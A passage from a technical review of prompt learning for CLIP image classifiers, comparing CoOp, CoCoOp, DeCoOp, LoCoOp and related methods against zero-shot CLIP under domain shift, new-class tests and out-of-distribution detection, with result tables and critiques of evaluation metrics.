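The average gain of 6.1 points is about three times the gain of a 4-vector CoOp prompt on the ImageNet variants with the same encoder. The largest gains are on actions, aircraft and cars, where CoOp also gained more than ten points without a domain shift. The prompt probably learned something about telling aircraft models apart that holds at any airport. Zhou and colleagues do not report accuracy on the training scenes, so it is unclear how much of the original gain was lost when the scene changed.

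### Changes in what the labels mean

Xiao and colleagues divide distribution shift into four kinds, according to which part of the joint distribution of images $X$ and labels $Y$ changes:

| Shift | Changes | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ |
| Label | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ |
| Concept | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$ |
| Conditional | $P(X \mid Y)$ | $P(Y)$ |

The paper tests covariate shift with the leave-one-domain-out experiments above. For label shift, it uses classes that had no training images, which is a new-class shift and a much harder test for CoOp.

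The concept-shift test keeps the ImageNet photographs but replaces the class names with broader ones. On this test, prompts trained with the original names do about as well as zero-shot CLIP. CoOp's accuracy is 69.35% and CoCoOp's is 69.77%, compared with 69.23% for zero-shot CLIP.

In the conditional-shift tests, each class keeps its name but its members change, so "carnivore" covers some kinds of animal in training and others at test time. On Living-17, a set of 17 animal classes, CoOp gains only 0.17 points. On Entity-30, which has 30 broader classes, it gains 10.07 points, rising from 67.95% to 78.02%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the broad names in Entity-30 make adapting to the task more valuable. If so, the large gain comes more from how badly "a photo of a carnivore" describes a picture of a particular animal than from resistance to shift.

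### Prompts that adapt to the domain

CoOp uses the same prompt vectors for every test image. Several other methods vary the prompt by domain, and they differ in the information they need about the target domain.

*Domain Prompt Learning for Efficiently Adapting CLIP to Unseen Domains* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that generates a prompt from a batch of unlabelled target-domain images. It passes each image through CLIP's frozen image encoder and then through a small trained network, which outputs prompt vectors. It averages these vectors over the batch and places the average before each class name. The network is trained only on source domains, but its output at test time depends on the target images.

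With ViT-B/16, this raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.6% over four benchmarks. Most of the increase came from TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose from 34.1% to 52.6%. On PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, the gains were 1.2 to 2.0 points. Much of the TerraIncognita gain probably has little to do with inferring the domain, since a conventional classifier on CLIP's frozen image features, without any prompt, reached 46.5%. The smaller gains are also unreliable. In a second run, which used lower-precision arithmetic, the method scored no higher on those three benchmarks than zero-shot CLIP had in the first run.

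Any-shift prompting needs only one test image and the list of class names. It works as follows:

1. Learn a training prompt in the form of a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance, instead of fixed vectors.
2. For each test image, give a small transformer network a sample from this distribution, the image vector and the text vectors of the class names.
3. Insert the prompt that the network produces into both of CLIP's encoders, and classify the image.

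Xiao and colleagues prepare the network for shifts by treating each new training batch as if it came from a test distribution and the earlier batches as the training data. They also train the prompt made from a single image to be close to one made from the whole batch with its correct labels. The method beats CoOp by 1.7 points on PACS, 4.0 on VLCS, 3.0 on Office-Home and 2.1 on DomainNet, and takes 0.13 seconds per step instead of 0.10.

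*CoDoL* (Conditional Domain prompt Learning) builds each prompt from a class name, such as "dog", the name of a training domain, such as "cartoon", and two sets of vectors, one for the task and one for the domain. A small network adjusts the domain vectors to each image. At test time, the method averages its class probabilities over all the training domains, so it doesn't need a domain label for the image. With ViT-B/16, it beats CoOp by 1.8 points on PACS, 5.6 on VLCS and 4.5 on Office-Home. Without the small network, the gains are 0.1, 3.2 and 2.1.

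*CoDoL* also includes an experiment without training, in which adding the correct domain name to the hand-written prompt raised zero-shot accuracy on PACS from 90.32% to 93.17%. CoOp, trained on three domains with what appears to be the same ResNet-50 encoder, reached 92.28%. When a user can name the target domain, adding that name to the prompt may therefore improve accuracy more than training a few thousand parameters, at least on a benchmark with seven easy classes.

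### Training on one domain

*CoDoL* repeats the PACS and VLCS tests with a single source domain. Each target domain is paired with three different sources, so the averages can be compared with the zero-shot averages from the paper's other test.

| Benchmark and encoder | Zero-shot | CoOp, three sources | CoOp, one source | CoCoOp, three sources | CoCoOp, one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 90.32 | 92.28 | 88.14 | 91.64 | 86.25 |
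| PACS, ViT-B/16 | 95.81 | 97.00 | 95.26 | 96.73 | 95.21 |
| VLCS, ResNet-50 | 76.43 | 81.87 | 78.31 | 82.30 | 75.44 |
| VLCS, ViT-B/16 | 80.57 | 82.98 | 79.25 | 83.59 | 79.72 |

When trained on three source domains, CoOp and CoCoOp both beat zero-shot CLIP in every row. When trained on one, CoOp does worse than zero-shot CLIP in three of the four rows, and CoCoOp does worse in all four. CoOp's one win, on VLCS with ResNet-50, may depend on a weak baseline, because *StylePrompter* reports a higher zero-shot accuracy there, 81.4%. The two papers give different sizes for VLCS, however, so their test images may differ. Three domains also supply more training images than one, so their variety may not be the only reason they work better.

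Accuracy drops much more in some individual comparisons than it does on average. CoOp scores below zero-shot CLIP in 22 of the 48 single-source comparisons. A prompt trained on the PACS sketches scores below zero-shot CLIP on all three other domains with both encoders. With ResNet-50, it scores 76.31% on photographs, compared with 98.56% for the hand-written prompt.

The exact size of that loss is unreliable, though it is much clearer that there is one. When *CoDoL* varied only the number of context vectors in its own method, prompts trained on sketches and tested on photographs with ResNet-50 ranged in accuracy from 74.83% to 91.72%. All nine settings were worse than zero-shot CLIP.

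### DomainNet, one prompt per domain

Nicolas, Chiaroni and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of single-source prompts in *MoP-CLIP*, a paper on models that learn new domains one after another. They trained a separate prompt on each DomainNet domain and tested each prompt on all six domains. They used S-Prompts, which adds learned vectors to the image encoder's input as well as to the text, so these prompts can change more than CoOp's.

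In the table below, each row is a test domain, and each of the first six columns is a training domain. The seventh column combines the prompts from the five domains other than the test domain. Nicolas and colleagues don't report zero-shot results in this comparison, so the last column gives Xiao and colleagues' zero-shot results for the same type of encoder.

| Test domain | Clip art | Infographic | Painting | Quick drawing | Real | Sketch | Five others combined | Zero-shot |
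|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 80.14 | 67.41 | 64.77 | 38.90 | 69.49 | 69.02 | 73.48 | 68.12 |
| Infographic | 44.59 | 60.65 | 43.24 | 15.36 | 48.93 | 36.08 | 50.40 | 46.36 |
| Painting | 59.56 | 61.88 | 78.00 | 24.97 | 64.43 | 57.32 | 67.93 | 56.18 |
| Quick drawing | 16.80 | 13.11 | 8.30 | 46.65 | 13.58 | 17.29 | 16.78 | 14.32 |
| Real | 78.35 | 79.38 | 75.83 | 45.44 | 87.94 | 71.79 | 83.48 | 78.82 |
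| Sketch | 61.51 | 59.18 | 55.22 | 30.43 | 61.59 | 72.97 | 66.31 | 60.69 |

Prompts average 71.1% accuracy on the domain they were trained on and 48.5% on the others. Even the best prompt from another domain scores 8.6 points lower than the domain's own prompt on real photographs and 29.4 points lower on quick drawings.

Much of that drop is the loss of the gain over zero-shot CLIP that comes from training in the test domain. Prompts trained in another domain are less accurate than zero-shot CLIP in 18 of 30 cases, and many of the differences are small. The clear exception is the prompt trained on quick drawings, which is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on all five other domains, by 31 points on average, although it more than triples zero-shot accuracy on quick drawings. The prompt trained on paintings is also less accurate on all five other domains, by 3 to 6 points. The prompt trained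 on real photographs is more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on four of the five other domains and 0.74 points less accurate on the fifth.

Comparing results across papers probably makes the learned prompts look better than they are. *StylePrompter* reports a zero-shot average of 57.7% on DomainNet with this encoder, 3.6 points above the average of the last column. With that higher baseline, some of the small gains over zero-shot CLIP would likely become losses.

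The five prompts do much better combined, although individually they are mostly worse than zero-shot CLIP. Nicolas and colleagues run the image through all five and average the class probabilities, giving more weight to training domains whose images resemble the test image. This requires no new training and beats zero-shot CLIP on every domain. The average accuracy is 59.7%, which is also above the 57.7% in *StylePrompter*. When their system instead uses only the prompt from the most similar domain, the average is 55.1%.

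### Which domain changes caused a loss

The direction of the domain shift matters as much as its size. Prompts trained on line drawings and tested on photographs did worse than zero-shot CLIP in all four available tests (PACS sketches with two encoders, and DomainNet sketches and quick drawings), by 3.5 to 33.4 points. In the other direction, prompts trained on PACS photographs beat zero-shot CLIP on sketches with both encoders. The prompt trained on DomainNet photographs also beat it on sketches but did slightly worse on quick drawings. This fits the ImageNet results, where prompts trained on photographs usually kept a small lead over zero-shot CLIP.

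Learned prompts can do worse than zero-shot CLIP even when the artistic style doesn't change. All four VLCS domains consist of photographs, yet CoOp trained on a single domain does worse on six of the twelve source-target pairs, the same six with both encoders. With ViT-B/16, prompts trained on Caltech-101 and prompts trained on LabelMe each score 10.9 points below zero-shot CLIP on SUN. In the *CoDoL* experiments, CoOp trained on all three other collections beat zero-shot CLIP on SUN by 3.2 points.

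Learned prompts have not shown a comparable loss when tested at new locations, but there is less evidence about this kind of shift. The large gain on TerraIncognita comes from a method that trained on images from several locations and also used unlabelled images from the new one, so it doesn't show how a fixed CoOp prompt trained at a single location would perform.

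## Prompts tested on classes they were not trained on

Most of the tests so far used test images from the same classes as the training images and changed only their look or setting. Learned prompts do worse than zero-shot CLIP more often, and by a larger margin, when the classes change.

### The base-to-new test

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues split the classes in each of 11 datasets in half. They trained prompts on the first half, the base classes, with 16 images per class, and then measured accuracy separately on the base classes and on the second half, the new classes. In each test, CLIP chose only among the names of the classes in that half. Both halves contain the same kind of images, so this is a new-class shift without a domain shift.

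These are the accuracies with ViT-B/16, in per cent, averaged over three runs for the learned prompts, which had four context vectors that started as "a photo of a":

| Dataset | Zero-shot, base | CoOp, base | Zero-shot, new | CoOp, new | CoCoOp, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.43 | 76.47 | 68.14 | 67.88 | 70.43 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 96.84 | 98.00 | 94.00 | 89.81 | 93.81 |
| Pets | 91.17 | 93.67 | 97.26 | 95.29 | 97.69 |
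| Cars | 63.37 | 78.12 | 74.89 | 60.40 | 73.59 |
| Flowers | 72.08 | 97.60 | 77.80 | 59.67 | 71.75 |
| Food | 90.10 | 88.33 | 91.22 | 82.26 | 91.29 |
| Aircraft | 27.19 | 40.44 | 36.29 | 22.30 | 23.71 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 69.36 | 80.60 | 75.35 | 65.89 | 76.86 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.24 | 79.44 | 59.90 | 41.18 | 56.00 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 56.48 | 92.19 | 64.05 | 54.74 | 60.04 |
| UCF101 (actions) | 70.53 | 84.69 | 77.50 | 56.05 | 73.45 |
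| Average | 69.34 | 82.69 | 74.22 | 63.22 | 71.69 |

Among standard accuracy tests, CoOp loses most clearly to zero-shot CLIP on new classes, where it is less accurate on all 11 datasets. It loses 11 points on average, with losses ranging from 0.26 points on ImageNet to 21.45 on the action recognition dataset. On base classes, CoOp gains 13.35 points on average and is less accurate than zero-shot CLIP only on the food dataset.

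Zhou and colleagues stress that CoOp is almost 20 points less accurate on new classes than on base classes. That comparison is less informative because the two halves of the classes are not equally hard. Zero-shot CLIP does 4.88 points better on the new ones.

CoOp's large gains on base classes often come with large losses on new ones, as on flowers and textures, but the two are only loosely related. CoOp makes by far its largest gain on satellite images, 35.71 points, and loses 9.31 points on the new classes. On food, it loses almost as much on new classes, 8.96 points, without gaining anything on the base classes.

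The average loss also varies between reports. The survey by Cui and colleagues lists CoOp at 67.99% on new classes, which would make the loss 6.2 points, although CoOp's base accuracy is almost the same as in the table. Different training settings are a likely reason.

### How CoCoOp conditions the prompt on the image

Zhou and colleagues blamed the loss on CoOp's fixed context vectors, which training fits to one particular set of classes. Their alternative, CoCoOp, adjusts the vectors to each image:

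1. Compute the image vector $f$ with CLIP's frozen image encoder.
2. Pass $f$ through a small network called the Meta-Net, which compresses its 512 numbers to 32 and expands them to 512 again. The output is a vector $\pi = h_\theta(f)$.
3. Add $\pi$ to every context vector, so that $v_m(x) = v_m + \pi$.
4. Place the adjusted vectors before each class name, run the text encoder, and classify the image with CLIP's usual formula.

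CoCoOp trains the context vectors and the Meta-Net together. On new classes, it recovers 8.47 of the 11 points that CoOp loses, but its accuracy on base classes is 2.22 points lower than CoOp's. It still trails zero-shot CLIP on new classes by an average of 2.53 points and does worse on seven of the 11 datasets. The aircraft dataset accounts for almost half of this gap, and CoCoOp's results on it vary widely between training runs.

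CoCoOp has 34,816 trainable parameters and CoOp only 2,048, so CoCoOp's higher accuracy on new classes might have come from the extra capacity. Zhou and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by lengthening CoOp's prompt from four vectors to 60, which gave it 30,720 parameters. Its accuracy on new classes fell from 67.88% to 65.34%, while CoCoOp's was 70.43%. This rules out extra capacity as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that conditioning on the image helps for the reason Zhou and colleagues gave.

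The drawback of CoCoOp is that it is slower than CoOp, because it has to run the text encoder on every class name again for each image. CoOp computes each class's text vector once and reuses it.

Ten of the 16 learned-prompt methods in Cui and colleagues' table beat zero-shot CLIP on new classes, so prompt learning does not inherently reduce accuracy on them. Some of these ten keep the prompt close to the hand-written text. The best method reaches 77.23%, three points above zero-shot CLIP. *A Retrospect to Multi-prompt Learning across Vision and Language* (2025) reports that giving CoOp several generated prompts raised its accuracy on new classes by 7.71 points.

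### From ImageNet to ten other datasets

Zhou and colleagues also trained prompts on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested them on the other ten datasets. Both the classes and the image domain change in this test, for example from photographs of objects to satellite images of land, so the result cannot show which change caused a loss. ImageNet also includes many everyday objects and dog breeds, so Caltech101 and the pets dataset differ less from the training data than the other datasets do. This test and the base-to-new test are still the standard ones. *PPOM* (2026) uses both, and CoOp is one of its four starting methods.

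The 2022 paper gave no zero-shot accuracies for this test. Shu and colleagues added them for the plain prompt "a photo of a", and the survey by Cui and colleagues has a higher set, probably from prompts worded for each dataset:

| Target | Zero-shot, plain prompt | Zero-shot, survey | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 93.35 | 92.94 | 93.70 | 94.43 |
| Pets | 88.25 | 89.07 | 89.14 | 90.14 |
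| Cars | 65.48 | 65.29 | 64.51 | 65.32 |
| Flowers | 67.44 | 71.30 | 68.71 | 71.88 |
| Food | 83.65 | 86.11 | 85.30 | 86.06 |
| Aircraft | 23.67 | 24.87 | 18.47 | 22.94 |
| SUN397 | 62.59 | 62.62 | 64.15 | 67.36 |
| DTD | 44.27 | 44.56 | 41.92 | 45.73 |
| EuroSAT | 42.01 | 47.69 | 46.39 | 45.37 |
| UCF101 | 65.13 | 66.77 | 66.55 | 68.21 |
| Average | 63.58 | 65.12 | 63.88 | 65.74 |

CoOp beats the plain prompt on seven of the ten datasets but beats the survey's baseline on only three. Its average is 0.30 points above the plain prompt's and 1.24 points below the survey baseline's. It also trails the ensemble of 80 templates, which averages 64.59%. When Shu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, CoOp averaged 63.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so its small lead over the plain prompt is not reliable. CoOp does worse than both baselines on aircraft, textures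 and cars.

CoCoOp also does better than CoOp here, but by how much is uncertain. Shu and colleagues got 64.63% in their main experiment and 65.23% over three seeds, compared with 65.74% in the original paper. All three are above the plain prompt, but only 65.23% and 65.74% are above the survey's baseline.

The two zero-shot columns also help estimate how much of an advantage tuned wording gave zero-shot CLIP in the base-to-new test. If such wording explains why the survey's baseline is higher, it adds about 1.5 points on average, which is far too little to account for an 11-point loss.

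ImageNet's broad range of classes probably limits how much accuracy prompts trained on it lose on other datasets. Shu and colleagues also trained prompts on each of the ten specialised datasets and tested them on the other nine, this time with ResNet-50. Every CoOp and CoCoOp prompt had lower average accuracy than zero-shot CLIP. A CoOp prompt trained on textures reached only 33.41% on flowers, compared with 61.75% for the hand-written prompt.

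### Mixing base and new classes

In the base-to-new test, CLIP chooses only among new class names when an image belongs to a new class. A deployed system would not know in advance that the class was new. *DECOOP* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from a different research group, raised this objection and proposed offering the base and new class names together for every image. The 2022 paper had included a small test of this kind, in which zero-shot CLIP averaged 65.22%, CoOp 65.55% and CoCoOp 69.13%.

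The 2024 experiments used 16 context vectors and five random seeds. The combined accuracies were:

| Datasets | Zero-shot, ViT-B/32 | CoOp, ViT-B/32 | Zero-shot, ViT-B/16 | CoOp, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.05 | 57.61 | 66.73 | 61.79 |
| EuroSAT | 38.17 | 51.07 | 41.40 | 59.65 |
| All 11 | 60.36 | 61.03 | 63.92 | 65.57 |
| All except EuroSAT | 62.58 | 62.02 | 66.18 | 66.16 |

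CoOp has a slightly higher average than zero-shot CLIP with both encoders, but the lead comes entirely from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. Without EuroSAT, CoOp's average is 0.56 points lower than zero-shot CLIP's with ViT-B/32 and the same with ViT-B/16. With both encoders, CoOp does worse than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and on the datasets of cars, food and scenes.

The loss of almost five points on ImageNet is surprising, since CoOp lost only 0.26 points on ImageNet's new classes in 2022 and gained on the base classes. The longer prompt may be the cause, because the 60-vector prompt also did worse on new classes.

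CoOp struggles partly because it is worse than zero-shot CLIP at telling images of base classes from images of new ones. Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this ability using the largest softmax probability over the base class names. With ViT-B/16, the average AUROC was 80.67% for zero-shot CLIP, 78.72% for CoCoOp and 75.81% for CoOp. CoOp did worse than zero-shot CLIP on every dataset except aircraft, where it was 0.17 points better.

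### Why the harmonic mean can mislead

Papers usually summarise the base-to-new test with the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

$$H = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}} \cdot \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}} + \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}}$$

In the 2022 results, $H$ is 71.66 for CoOp and 71.70 for zero-shot CLIP, so CoOp's gain on base classes and its loss on new ones cancel out. But $H$ ignores any confusion between the two groups, because neither accuracy allows for it. An invented case with 100 images from each half shows how $H$ can rise while combined accuracy falls:

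| | Base correct, separate | New correct, separate | H | Base correct, all names | New correct, all names | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 70 | 70.0 | 65 | 65 | 65% |
| After training | 85 | 62 | 71.7 | 82 | 44 | 63% |

After training, CLIP assigns 18 new-class images to a base class when all the names are available, although it labels them correctly when choosing among only the new names. The same thing happened in the 2024 experiments with SHIP, a prompt learning method that adds a generator of synthetic image features. With ViT-B/32, SHIP raised the average $H$ from 67.13 to 69.25, while combined accuracy fell from 60.36% to 59.91%. CoOp had the reverse effect on textures with ViT-B/16, lowering $H$ by 0.10 but raising combined accuracy by 3.62 points.

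Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenworldAUC* that combined accuracy has the weakness of depending on the mix of base-class and new-class test images. With all class names available, CoOp's accuracy on new-class images in the 2024 ViT-B/16 experiments was 57.73%, against 65.49% for zero-shot CLIP. If there are equal numbers of base-class and new-class images, CoOp's overall lead of 1.65 points implies that it gains about 11 points on base-class images. CoOp would then do worse than zero-shot CLIP overall whenever base classes made up less than about 41% of the images.

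Hua and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on the mix. It takes every pair of one base-class and one new-class image, and counts the pair as a success if two conditions hold:

- The base-class image gets the higher score for belonging to a base class.
- CLIP labels both images correctly within their own groups.

The reported averages are 47.59% for CoOp and 47.83% for zero-shot CLIP. However, the 11 CoOp results in the table average 49.11%, so either the reported CoOp average or one of the results is wrong. If the individual results are right, CoOp is ahead by 1.3 points, but the lead again disappears when EuroSAT is excluded.

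### The decomposition behind DeCoOp

Zhou and colleagues (2024) split the problem into two steps. Let $\mathcal{Y}_b$ be the set of base classes, $\mathcal{Y}_n$ the set of new classes, and $k$ whichever of $b$ and $n$ is correct for the image. The probability of the correct class $y$ is then

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \in \mathcal{Y}_k \mid x)\; P(y \mid y \in \mathcal{Y}_k, x)$$

The first factor measures how well CLIP detects the right group of classes, and the second measures how well it classifies within that group. If CLIP gives the new classes a total probability of 0.6 for an image of a cat, and "cat" gets 0.9 of that, the probability of "cat" is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Cross-entropy takes the negative log of this product, so the loss is the sum of the two errors, 0.51 + 0.11 = 0.62.

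This suggests a hybrid, which the paper calls Decomposed Prompt Tuning (DePt). If zero-shot CLIP's top choice among all the names is a base class, the learned prompt classifies the image. Otherwise the hand-written prompt does. The paper's theorem makes three assumptions:

- Zero-shot CLIP's average detection loss is at most $\epsilon$.
- Its average classification loss within each group is at most $\delta$.
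- The learned prompt's average classification loss on base classes is at most $\delta - \Delta$.

If a share $\alpha$ of the test images belongs to base classes, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H_{\text{zero-shot}}] \le \epsilon + \delta, \qquad \mathbb{E}[H_{\text{DePt}}] \le \epsilon + \delta - \alpha\Delta$$

where $H$ now stands for cross-entropy. The proof adds the detection and classification losses and replaces $\delta$ with $\delta - \Delta$ for the base-class images.

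The theorem compares two upper bounds on the loss, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. This is easy to fix, because the losses add up exactly before the proof introduces the bounds. More seriously, the proof uses the learned prompt for every base-class image, whereas the actual rule uses it only when the detector picks a base class. The theorem also doesn't compare DePt with the learned prompt alone.

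The experiments support the idea better than the theorem does. With ViT-B/16, DePt reached a combined accuracy of 68.03%, above both CoOp (65.57%) and zero-shot CLIP (63.92%). The full method, DeCoOp (Decomposed Context Optimization), replaces the detector with three trained ones. Each treats some base classes as new and learns to be less certain about them. DeCoOp also trains a separate prompt for each detector and uses an ensemble of hand-written prompts for images that seem to belong to new classes. It reached 69.69%, compared with 65.39% for the ensemble alone and 67.67% for CoCoOp. DeCoOp needs the names of the new classes at test time, so it does not solve the harder problem of detecting unnamed classes.

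### New classes and domain shift compared

The 11-point loss is not evidence that CoOp fails under domain shift. Five of the subjects in the base-to-new test also appear in DOSCO-2k, the benchmark that changes the scene but keeps the classes. With the same encoder and the same number of context vectors, CoOp's accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy was:

| Subject | New classes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
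| Aircraft | −13.99 | +8.0 |
| Cars | −14.49 | +7.5 |
| Caltech objects | −4.19 | +2.1 |
| Pets | −1.97 | +2.7 |
| Actions | −21.45 | +12.1 |

The amounts of training data differ, but the sign changes in every row. What helps CoOp recognize known aircraft models in new scenes seems to hurt it on other aircraft models. The base-to-new test shows that a prompt can learn something specific to its training data, but not whether it has also learned the look of the training images, because the test images have the same look.

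The new classes are new to the prompt, but CLIP's training data probably included most of them. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) tested how much prompt learning relies on this. They weakened the parts of CLIP that mattered for a benchmark's classes but not for other data, then trained CoOp on labelled images of those classes. Its accuracy, averaged over seven datasets and several numbers of shots, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. CoOp therefore depends heavily on what CLIP learned in pretraining, and its drop in accuracy from base to new classes is better read as the prompt making that knowledge harder to use than as a failure to learn unfamiliar classes.

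Hua and colleagues combined class shift and domain shift by training prompts on half of ImageNet's classes and testing them on all the classes of the four ImageNet variants. On their pairwise measure, CoOp led zero-shot CLIP by 1.62 points on ImageNet and by 0.39 on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, but trailed by 0.46 on ImageNet-R and 0.88 on ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-Sketch has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so CoOp's drop from a lead to a deficit there comes from the change in images.

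## Detecting unknown classes on standard benchmarks

A learned prompt may detect unknown classes worse than zero-shot CLIP when the known classes appear as sketches. Domain shift is the cause only if the same prompt does no worse than zero-shot CLIP when the known classes appear in images like the training images. Standard OOD detection benchmarks test prompts on such images, because their known-class test images come from the same dataset as the training images.

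The unknown-class images usually come from four other collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (surfaces and materials). Researchers first remove any classes that overlap with the known ones.

### The same prompts under three scores

Ming and Li trained CoOp and CoCoOp with 16 shots on five datasets. They used ViT-B/16 and four context vectors initialized from "a photo of a". The table shows FPR95 on four of the datasets, averaged over the four collections of unknown images. The three scores are the largest softmax probability at CLIP's default temperature of 0.01, the MCM score, and the highest cosine similarity without a softmax.

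| Known classes | Prompt | Softmax, τ = 0.01 | MCM | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Zero-shot | 14.07 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| | CoOp | 23.23 | 2.71 | 0.36 |
| | CoCoOp | 12.08 | 1.91 | 0.49 |
| Pets | Zero-shot | 28.00 | 3.02 | 0.07 |
| | CoOp | 15.64 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| | CoCoOp | 13.71 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Cars | Zero-shot | 14.60 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| | CoOp | 17.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| | CoCoOp | 15.97 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
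| Caltech objects | Zero-shot | 17.88 | 15.28 | 37.96 |
| | CoOp | 26.66 | 6.41 | 8.35 |
| | CoCoOp | 19.13 | 5.02 | 5.94 |

With the MCM score, the prompts learned by CoOp and CoCoOp both beat zero-shot CLIP on all four datasets. With the same prompts and images at CLIP's default temperature, CoOp does worse than zero-shot CLIP on three of the datasets and CoCoOp does worse on two.

CoOp's training widens the gap between the best-matching class and the next-best ones on images of known classes. It may do the same on images of unknown classes, which would raise their low-temperature scores and make the model overconfident. This score is the confidence that CLIP reports when it classifies an image, so someone who trains a prompt and then rejects low-confidence images may end up with a worse detector than before.

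With the MCM score, there are gains on all four datasets, but three of them left little room for improvement. On food, pets and cars, zero-shot CLIP already mistakes at most about 3% of the unknown images for known ones. The Caltech dataset, which has a wide mix of objects, leaves more room, and CoOp cuts FPR95 there by more than half. Ming and Li found that both methods moved known-class images closer to their nearest class text and unknown-class images further away, by a few degrees.

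Learned prompts can improve detection without improving accuracy. On food images, CoOp was 0.6 points less accurate than zero-shot CLIP but detected unknown classes slightly better with the MCM score. On car images, it was 13 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP, but detection hardly changed.

### More scores on ImageNet

In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested many more scores, applying 17 of them to zero-shot CLIP, CoOp and three other learned-prompt methods, all with ViT-B/16. CoOp had 20 training images per class. One benchmark used ImageNet's classes as the known ones and the usual four collections as unknown. The other used CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, and split each group of related species into half known and half unknown.

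These are the FPR95 values for some of the scores:

| Score | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, CoOp | CUB, zero-shot | CUB, CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine | 46.7 | 53.8 | 71.2 | 65.8 |
| MCM | 37.6 | 36.1 | 73.0 | 67.8 |
| MCM plus image regions | 35.7 | 30.0 | 76.3 | 73.4 |
| Negative labels | 25.4 | 40.2 | 74.8 | 72.2 |
| Conjugated semantic pool | 22.3 | 34.3 | 83.5 | 68.4 |
| Component-based | 18.6 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 10.7 |

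On ImageNet, CoOp has a lower FPR95 than zero-shot CLIP with five of the 17 scores, the same FPR95 with one, and a higher FPR95 with 11. Its AUROC is higher with nine scores and lower with eight. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the ranking. With the highest cosine as the score, CoOp's AUROC is 0.2 points better than zero-shot CLIP's, but its FPR95 is 7.1 points worse.

Some of CoOp's largest losses come with two scores, negative labels and the conjugated semantic pool, that also compare the image with names from outside the known classes. CoOp fits its context vectors only to the known names, and the base-to-new test showed that they often work badly with other names, so a loss is unsurprising. But this can't be the whole explanation, because CoOp beats zero-shot CLIP on CUB with the same two scores.

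The component-based score is the study's own method. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, such as the handle of a basket. The method then finds these parts in the image and checks how well they match their names and whether their arrangement resembles that in a sample of training images. With this score, CoOp does better than zero-shot CLIP on both benchmarks.

Excluding the component-based scores, zero-shot CLIP has the best result on ImageNet, an AUROC of 95.7% with the conjugated semantic pool. CoOp's best is 92.6%. Comparing the two prompts with MCM alone would not show this.

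### LoCoOp and the effect of training images

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, argue that CoOp's training also brings the class texts closer to whatever else is in the picture. If many training photographs of dogs show grass, the text vector for "dog" may come to match grass, and a picture of grass without a dog may then get a high score. Their method, Local regularized Context Optimization (LoCoOp), uses the backgrounds of the training images as examples of what the class texts should not match:

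1. Divide the training image into the 14 × 14 regions for which ViT-B/16 computes separate vectors.
2. Compute class probabilities for each region, using the current prompt.
3. Mark a region as irrelevant if the image's correct class is not among the region's 200 most probable classes, out of 1,000.
4. Train the prompt with CoOp's usual loss on the whole image, plus a term that makes the class probabilities of the irrelevant regions more even.

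For an irrelevant region $j$ with class probabilities $p_j$, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CoOp}} - 0.25\,H(p_j), \qquad H(p_j) = -\sum_{i} p_j(i)\log p_j(i)$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when all classes are equally probable, so the new term makes the region's cosines with all the class texts equal. Miyai and colleagues describe this as pushing the background away from the class texts, although the equal cosines can be high or low. Equal cosines suit the MCM score, which is then at its minimum of $1/K$.

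The following results use ViT-B/16 and the MCM score, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes and the usual four collections of unknown images. The learned-prompt results are averages over three runs.

| Prompt | Shots | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 42.82 | 90.76 | 67.01 |
| CoOp | 1 | 44.81 | 90.03 | 66.23 |
| CoOp | 2 | 41.85 | 90.46 | – |
| CoOp | 4 | 40.39 | 90.92 | – |
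| CoOp | 16 | 36.83 | 91.93 | 72.10 |
| LoCoOp | 1 | 40.17 | 91.53 | 66.88 |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 33.98 | 92.69 | 71.70 |

With one shot, CoOp is worse than zero-shot CLIP on all three measures, even without domain shift. With two shots, its FPR95 is better than zero-shot CLIP's but its AUROC is still worse. With four or more shots, it is better on both. Researchers who train on very few images and test under domain shift could easily attribute a loss to the shift when it was already there.

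Even CoOp's 16-shot gain depends heavily on which unknown images are in the test:

| Unknown images | Zero-shot AUROC | CoOp AUROC, 16-shot | LoCoOp AUROC, 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.61 | 94.43 | 95.45 |
| SUN | 92.56 | 92.29 | 93.35 |
| Places | 89.76 | 89.74 | 90.64 |
| Textures | 86.10 | 91.24 | 91.32 |

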